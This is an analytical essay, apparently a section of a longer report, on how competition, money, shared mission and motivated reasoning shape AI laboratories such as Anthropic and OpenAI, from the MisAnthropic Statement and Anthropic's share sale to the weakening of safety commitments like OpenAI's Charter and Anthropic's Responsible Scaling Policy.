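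Race rhetoric can also make it harder for those who used it to change course. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for regulation in September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

### Recruits and investors

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has long told people worried about AI that a job at a leading laboratory may be among the most useful they could take. It also warns that some of these jobs may do harm, particularly those that make models more capable. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked the organisation to remove OpenAI from its job board because he no longer trusted the company. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs that it thought could improve safety.

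Such advice helps a laboratory with a good reputation recruit people whom a high salary might not persuade. How much this speeds up AI depends on what they would have done instead. A researcher who would otherwise have gone to Google adds little to the industry's total effort, but one who would have gone into biology adds more. Idealistic employees can also make trouble for their employers. Drawing on more than two dozen anonymous interviews, Axios reported that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic fear their leaders care too much about winning, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026).

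Early investors seem to have cared about safety too. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021 for AI that people could better understand and control. Another $580 million followed in April 2022, most of it from FTX, whose founder said he wanted to give his fortune to causes such as AI safety. Anthropic had raised about $700 million before it released its first Claude model in March 2023. It had no sales to judge, so investors had to rely on the founders' aims and abilities. But several founders had just helped build GPT-3 and could probably have raised money without mentioning safety.

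Anthropic's safety reputation explains less of the later investment in the company. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, which would interest almost any investor. Amodei sees reputation and revenue as compatible explanations. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that safe models sell because businesses want models they can understand and control. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, calls the company's image a "veneer of safety" that it has used for marketing.

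Anthropic's investors have also accepted limits on their power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But investors will accept a powerful founder even without a safety mission, as Meta's investors have long done with Mark Zuckerberg.

### The share prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it the company described a "virtuous cycle". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic meant that each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage, rather than that a safe reputation brings in money for more safety research. It was advertising an early form of recursive self-improvement, which its own leaders have called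 especially dangerous.

Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it failed. He also thinks that the company played down the danger and barely mentioned human extinction. But the Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports that nearly a third of the draft was about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

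Both accounts may be right, since a long list of risks can still contain very little about extinction. The list is poor evidence that Anthropic uses warnings to sell shares, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if they do not. The company had more choice about how to present itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company claimed a "different approach from that of a typical company" and suggested it was especially well placed to deal with the dangers.

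### Money and criticism

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* says that AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little, which it attributes to a "halo effect" and to money. It says that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers fear for their grants and careers if they speak out. The company's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and its public offering made those shares much easier to turn into donations.

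For years the largest funder of AI safety work was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, so calling Anthropic the "sole funder" is an exaggeration, at least historically. But Anthropic has close ties to the major donors. Moskovitz invested in its first round, as did Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. Many people who depend on these donors know that criticizing Anthropic could upset someone who matters to them, even if nobody has threatened their funding.

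Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wrote in November 2026 that numerous safety groups had privately agreed with a statement against Anthropic but felt unable to sign it (reported in Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). Hendrycks did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check his claim, and some groups may have had other objections that they kept to themselves out of politeness. Friendly relations with Anthropic may also have a cause other than fear, since people who think it is the most responsible developer have an honest reason to criticise it less.

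### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which Hendrycks had in mind, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

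The Center for AI Safety organised the petition. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said only that it had "joined" the coalition, but it later told its newsletter readers that it had led the effort. At least 80 prominent people had signed by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the total later passed 1,000.

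The signatories disagree sharply about how fast AI should develop. Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI want to slow or stop it. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, also signed. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition disagreed about almost everything except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

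The center gave three grounds for the accusation. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage. The prospectus supports this, but Anthropic is not the only company pursuing recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said his company is doing so because there is no other way to stay at the frontier.

The second is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The company had made that change openly in February and argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

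The third concerns lobbying, and the record is mixed. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the center says Anthropic resisted several safety bills, including California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices. The center replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists rules that would limit its plans.

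A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law, which gives this reply some support. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only in return for a very strong national standard, and promised to revise the draft. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard was nowhere near strong enough.

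Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the Statement, but others objected to it. Dellinger thought it so vague that almost anyone could sign it. Nathan Lambert, who advocates for AI models that anyone can download, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the wording too strong. Some signatories also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though he left in 2025, and Verdon worries less about weak safeguards than about Anthropic imposing safety rules on everyone else. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accuses the safety groups behind the Statement of wanting to control AI themselves, through government.

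The Statement had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, slightly above the $1.4 trillion that Exame had reported as the top of the expected range. Most investors had probably placed their orders before the Statement appeared, though they may also have been paying for Anthropic's growth and cared little about its safety reputation.

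### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

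In May 2025 Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic exaggerated them without evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a new body to test models before release. He compared the body to an American vehicle licensing office, where developers would wait in line while China pulled ahead.

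Sacks's charge is hard to reconcile with SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic but not a start-up. The charge is more plausible for mandatory testing before release, because a large company can afford a long delay more easily than a small one. That would depend on details such as whether small developers were exempt.

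Sacks and the Center for AI Safety both accuse Anthropic of self-serving lobbying, but Sacks thinks it wants too much regulation and the center thinks it wants too little. Both could be partly right if Anthropic prefers rules that are easy for it to follow and hard for others. A company that sincerely believed its own practices were about right would naturally prefer such rules too.

There is good evidence that the concern is sincere. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it" in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Coxon gave up his job to speak, and Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he thought AI was already moving too fast. Mowshowitz points out that laboratories discourage current employees from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if the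 warnings were advertising.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company might want publicity about danger and still want to control what its chief executive says. The private worries that Axios uncovered are more persuasive, because nobody voiced them to attract customers. Companies can also benefit from fears they really hold. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

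The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried about AI and thinks this makes their example more harmful. He argues that if people who fear AI are willing to build it, everyone else will feel free to do the same. Google and OpenAI were building large models before Anthropic existed, so its example did not prompt them to start. The argument is more convincing about individual researchers, who might have hesitated to join any frontier laboratory if the people most worried about AI had all refused to work at one.

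## How shared belief in a mission shapes judgement inside a laboratory

People who join a frontier laboratory because they fear AI spend years among colleagues who share that fear. This may make them quicker to notice danger, or better at explaining why their own company should carry on. Shaya Zarkesh thinks his time at Anthropic made him better at justifying the company's continued work. His letter to former colleagues is dated 26 November 2026, a week after the company's shares began trading, and its web address includes the phrase "the paradox of competitive altruism".

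Psychologists use "competitive altruism" to describe people competing to look generous. Zarkesh uses it to mean believing that your own lead is good for the world, which turns staying ahead into a moral duty. In *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, 杨 (2026) explains the term to Chinese readers as meaning that the lead is no longer only a commercial goal but also has a moral justification.

### The argument in the letter

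Zarkesh starts from the premise, which he still considers sincere, that the world is better off if the people developing AGI understand its risks and will make sacrifices to avoid them. If Anthropic's staff are more careful than their rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead. A decision that might let a rival overtake it then looks bad for the world as well as for the business, so it needs a very strong justification. Zarkesh writes that he was gradually disturbed by how strong that justification had to be.

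Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier depends on not trusting anyone else to lead, so an employee who comes to think better of OpenAI has less reason to feel good about his own work. The break-even formula shows why. In its first example, the careful laboratory lowered total risk by 3 percentage points. If its staff decide that the rival's risk is 14% instead of 20%, the benefit falls to 1.2 points, although nothing at their own company has changed. Nobody can measure the rival's risk, so wishful thinking can easily influence the estimate.

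Zarkesh uses the argument to explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also mentions the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This history fits his theory, but Anthropic could also have changed its strategy because it had found customers and wanted to keep them.

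He also credits Anthropic with making meaningful sacrifices by bringing in outside evaluators, delaying a pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These steps count against the strictest version of his argument, which holds that the company could never justify risking its lead.

His practical complaint is that distrust makes Anthropic less persuasive. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. He objected that Amodei had mentioned OpenAI's publication of its training losses only dismissively, and called his own earlier view of Altman "far too cynical". IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. If he is right, the "race to the top" works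 less well than Anthropic hopes, because rivals are less willing to copy a company that treats them as villains.

*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. But Amodei had already answered a similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, by listing decisions that had worked against Anthropic's commercial interests, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

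Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to the belief Zarkesh describes. Yet, as Mowshowitz points out, Amodei has also conceded that a company can lead a race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

### Others who left or stayed

Jacob Coxon described the same belief two months before Zarkesh's letter. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts that TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces, he says many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build superintelligence themselves.

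Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, also cited the race against less responsible developers, along with commercial incentives, as a reason companies continue. He was speaking for himself and about developers in general. Marks, Coxon and Zarkesh have all worked at Anthropic and describe much the same reasoning, though Zarkesh wrote after the other two had posted and may have picked up some of it from them.

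Evan Hubinger's response shows that an employee can fear AI and remain loyal to a company building it. He agreed with Coxon about the danger, but he said that Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign. These positions are consistent, because the more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more it matters to them who builds it first. Alarm alone will therefore not necessarily make an employee want the company to stop. Hubinger had led a team whose duties included looking for safety mistakes at Anthropic. When he asked the public for suggestions, he said that people were welcome to tell Anthropic to shut down, but that he had heard it before and would not find it very useful.

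People outside Anthropic share Hubinger's alarm. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) notes that the second figure is close to Hubinger's, although his estimate covers only the next decade. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey makes it harder to dismiss the fear as something Anthropic's staff talked one another into.

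Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI was nearly the opposite of Zarkesh's about Anthropic. He and Ilya Sutskever led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 with a similar criticism. Mowshowitz says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not even especially worried about extinction.

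If Leike and Robinson are right, OpenAI's problem was that too few people with power cared enough about safety, and more belief in the mission might have helped. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving, so he evidently still thought a frontier laboratory was a good place for his research.

Some people join Anthropic without accepting that it must win. Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left the foundation in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but that he could still do good there. Marks says he stays because his research might make extinction less likely. These are claims about their own work that could be true even if the world would be safer without Anthropic, so they do little to defend the company.

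### Motivated reasoning

Zarkesh writes that he did not recognise the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he had left. Motivated reasoning occurs when people's wishes influence how they look for evidence and judge it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can believe what they want to only if they find reasons that would convince a neutral observer, so they search their memories selectively and inspect unwelcome evidence more closely. They can therefore feel objective while doing this, and intelligence does not protect them if it makes such reasons easier to find.

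In one of Kunda's experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine could give women a serious disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no such difference among men. The gap among women disappeared when the article described the disease as mild. This suggests that the threat caused the doubt, because heavy coffee drinkers who simply knew more about caffeine would have doubted both versions.

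A study of bargaining more closely resembles the rivalry between laboratories. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's. They tried to agree on a settlement, and each could earn a bonus by guessing what a judge would award.

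| When students learned which side they were on | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the papers | about $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading the papers | about $6,900 | 6% |

Both groups of students read the same papers and had the same incentive to guess accurately. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how the students read the evidence, and made agreement harder. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI learn almost everything about each other's companies after choosing a side. If they are biased in the same way, they could reject a plan for slowing down that would benefit both companies.

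The students had no mission, since the researchers assigned the sides. So this kind of bias does not require anyone to believe they are saving the world, and a purely commercial laboratory would have it too. A mission could still strengthen the bias, because an Anthropic employee who changed his mind about OpenAI might have to accept that he had been doing harm. A mission also gives people a noble reason to carry on. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, wrote in a 2016 memo that connecting people justified the company's pursuit of growth, even if somebody died in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook. He later said he had written it to provoke debate and had never agreed with it.

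Neither experiment involved AI companies, and having a motive to believe something does not make it false. Some of the reasons Anthropic's staff have for distrusting OpenAI, such as Leike's account of his team, would be reasons for anyone to distrust it. The distrust also predates Anthropic, so the company's commercial interests could have sustained it but cannot have created it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, reports that Amodei has long feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and that while still at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed out printed copies.

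A better sign of bias would be a view of rivals that never improves, whatever they do. The evidence for this is mixed. Zarkesh regards the publication of OpenAI's training losses as an act of good faith, but he admits that OpenAI may want a speed limit based on those losses out of self-interest. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, compared the essays that Anthropic and OpenAI published that week and found that Amodei made regulation central while OpenAI's leaders did not address it. An unbiased reader at Anthropic could have welcomed the disclosure and still been wary of OpenAI.

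### Moral licensing

Another theory, moral licensing, predicts that people who have done something good feel free to behave worse afterwards. In a typical experiment, some participants recall a good deed or make an ethical choice, and then everyone gets a chance to cheat, donate money or treat someone unfairly. In an AI laboratory, moral licensing would mean that staff who have published valuable safety research feel entitled to take a risk with the next model.

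Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 such studies, with 7,397 participants, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had done the good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

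But journals prefer to publish positive results, so averaging the available studies can overstate the effect. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, reanalysed the data using two methods to correct for this bias. One reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) tried three times to reproduce a well-known finding that buying environmentally friendly products makes people more likely to cheat, and failed each time.

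A newer analysis of more than 100 experiments, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), may explain some of the inconsistency. The licensing effect was about 0.6 when somebody else had seen the good deed, but only about 0.14 when nobody had. This suggests that people behave worse after a good deed mainly because others already think well of them, and much less because they privately feel virtuous.

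AI laboratories do their good deeds in public, so the newer result makes licensing somewhat more plausible for them. But the experiments usually lasted less than an hour and involved minor misbehaviour, which is very unlike training a frontier model. Zarkesh's argument does not depend on licensing, because someone who believes that Anthropic's lead protects the world sees pushing the frontier as another good deed, rather than a lapse that past good deeds excuse.

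### Working for a cause

Belief also affects how hard people work and how much an employer has to pay them. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005).

In a simple version, a worker chooses an effort level, e, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the project succeeds. The effort costs the worker e²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays a bonus, b, and the worker also gets satisfaction worth θ from having advanced the mission. The worker does best by choosing e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b from each success, so it chooses the bonus that makes (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible, which is:

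b = (π − θ)/2

This holds as long as θ is smaller than π and the worker has no better offer elsewhere. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and chooses an effort of 0.4. A worker who values the mission at 0.4 gets half the bonus, 0.2, but chooses 50% more effort, 0.6.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that people work harder for a mission they share. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2016) randomly assigned people to prepare letters for one of the American presidential campaigns. Those working for the candidate they preferred prepared considerably more letters than those working for the opponent, and payment by results raised output mainly in the second group.

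A laboratory whose staff believe in its mission can get more work from the same budget. The extra work is a benefit if the laboratory reduces AI risk, but it increases the harm if the laboratory adds to that risk. Believing in the mission does not ensure that the staff are right about it.

The prediction about low pay fits Anthropic's early years better than the present. Amodei said in 2025 that many employees had turned down very large offers from Meta, which suggests that they valued something besides money, though some of them also owned Anthropic shares that were rising fast in value. Pay alone has since become a strong reason to join. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worries that new hires are not coming for the mission.

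Besley and Ghatak also warn that an organisation full of believers may resist change, because its staff chose it for what it was. At Anthropic, such resistance could protect safety if employees objected to a commercial shortcut, but it could equally make them slow to accept that the original plan was a mistake.

### Shares, friends and contracts

Almost all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have been millionaires since its share sale, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary. Their wealth still depends partly on the company's success, so a rule that slowed Anthropic down, or evidence that its models were unsafe, could lower the value of their shares.

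People who plan to give most of the money away, as Anthropic's founders do, are still under this pressure, because they have an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise. Carlsmith accepted equity and said he would try to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, though he recognised that the incentive might still distort his judgement. A reader asked why someone whose job was to evaluate Claude's character should own shares at all, since he might have to conclude that the model was unsafe to release.

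Money can also make employees less likely to stay quiet, because those who have recently become rich can afford to quit. If shares were the main reason employees stayed quiet, resignations should become more common once they can sell them.

Olson describes Anthropic as having deep roots in "insular" AI safety communities. Many of its employees came from the same few organisations and know one another outside work, so someone who decides that the company is harmful may lose friends as well as a salary. Zarkesh called the culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but says he did not see then how its distrust was turning important potential partners into enemies. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei talks to the whole staff at length twice a month about AI, politics and war, in meetings that employees call his "vision quest". Some of them also joke at work that he has a "derangement syndrome" about Altman,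 which suggests that they do not defer to him entirely.

Contracts have sometimes silenced people who left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms.

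Anthropic had used similar promises on a smaller scale. In July 2024, after Oliver Habryka raised the matter on LessWrong, the co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some severance agreements had banned criticism of the company. He said the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with a safety concern. Ordinary confidentiality rules remain, and they can prevent a former employee from giving the details that would make a warning convincing. Current staff may be cautious even without a rule. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications team before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself.

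These pressures exist at any technology company with valuable shares. Anthropic may be unusual in that the money, the friendships and the moral argument all favour staying, so an employee there cannot easily tell which of these is their reason for staying.

### Who speaks up

People who resign in public are not representative of those who work in laboratories. They are more likely to be unhappy, articulate and able to afford to quit, and they have a decision to justify. A researcher who quit because they thought the company was harmful would find it awkward to discover later that it was not. Landymore writes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that some resignation letters are advertisements for the writer's next company.

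That suspicion is harder to apply to Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and left in February 2026, hoping to study poetry. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that he gave no example. His letter therefore supports the idea that good people at Anthropic felt pressure to compromise, but it doesn't show that they did anything dangerous as a result.

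The people who stay are also a selected group. Zarkesh notes that few employees leave Anthropic, and in 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of the company's staff were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But the figure for Google DeepMind was 78%, so an unusually strong mission is not the only thing that keeps people in a laboratory. Some people who disagree with their employer leave without saying so, and others may never have applied.

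People who leave also change their minds in different directions. Zarkesh became more charitable towards OpenAI after hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, while Coxon, who had worked at both companies, concluded that neither was acting responsibly. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff may judge their rivals fairly and still be too generous to themselves. To learn whether its employees are too harsh on rivals, too lenient on their own company, or both, a laboratory could ask them anonymously, when they join and every year afterwards, how much risk they think each company's work carries, and let outsiders compare the answers.

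## How safety commitments weaken under competition

People who suspect that success will bias their judgement can make a promise while the stakes are still low. AI laboratories have made many such promises, and several have weakened in a similar way. The company made the promise when it was easy to keep. Then a rival caught up, keeping the promise would have threatened the company's lead, and the company reinterpreted it or replaced it with a weaker one.

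Suppose a laboratory promises to stop work for three months whenever its newest model fails a safety test. With a one-year lead, it would still be nine months ahead after a stop, but with a two-month lead it would end up a month behind. The promise becomes much harder to keep as the lead shrinks. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to carry out later. The laboratory can make its promise more believable by letting somebody else enforce it, such as a court or an independent board.

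### OpenAI's Charter and computing pledge

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

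OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. No such project was close at the time, so OpenAI didn't have to give anything up. The promise also left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how near it was to AGI. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to put safety first, looks like the sort of project the Charter described. In 2024 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. OpenAI could avoid the clause by doubting his forecast or Anthropic's caution, and it has never publicly declared that a rival met the conditions.

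OpenAI's Charter came closest to being tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Reuters reported that the directors asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that Amodei declined. But the directors were trying to resolve a crisis, and there is no public evidence that they were invoking the Charter.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Because the pledge was based on 2023 computing power, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later. Fortune reported in May 2024, based on interviews with people who knew the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised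 share and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after making the pledge.

### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, so it was a small sacrifice at the time.

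In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the non-profit in control but still abolished its cap on investors' returns. Sam Altman explained that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, because he cited competitors as a reason for dropping the cap.

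OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It lost its claim to nearly all the profit that an extremely successful AGI would make, but it still formally controls the company.

### DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk, who was one of the people meant to supervise DeepMind, took part in the meeting and helped launch a competitor, OpenAI, a few months later.

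DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that they wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google, which was paying for DeepMind's research and covering its losses, ended the talks. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to move faster.

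Competition explains only part of this history. Google resisted giving up control well before ChatGPT, and any owner might be reluctant to hand an expensive subsidiary to outsiders. The link to competition is clearer in Google's February 2025 decision to drop its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis helped write the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

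### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic's published statements did not promise that it would stay behind its rivals, though many people believe it broke a promise not to advance the frontier. In its core views of March 2023, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 but began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Around the same time, it told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

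Some people understood Anthropic to have committed to more restraint in private than it had in public. On 4 March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most common tests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, then said online that Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

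Defenders could argue that Claude 3 was not a meaningful advance because it was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was already a year old. Without a record of the conversations, outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei changed his mind, spoke loosely or was misunderstood. But the vagueness helped Anthropic, because supporters who disliked racing could believe it would hold back while investors read that it meant to lead.

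### The Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026

Anthropic made its most detailed safety promises in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The policy required Anthropic to test its models at least every three months, and to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

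Anthropic revised the policy several times over the next two years. According to its log of the changes (2026), in October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

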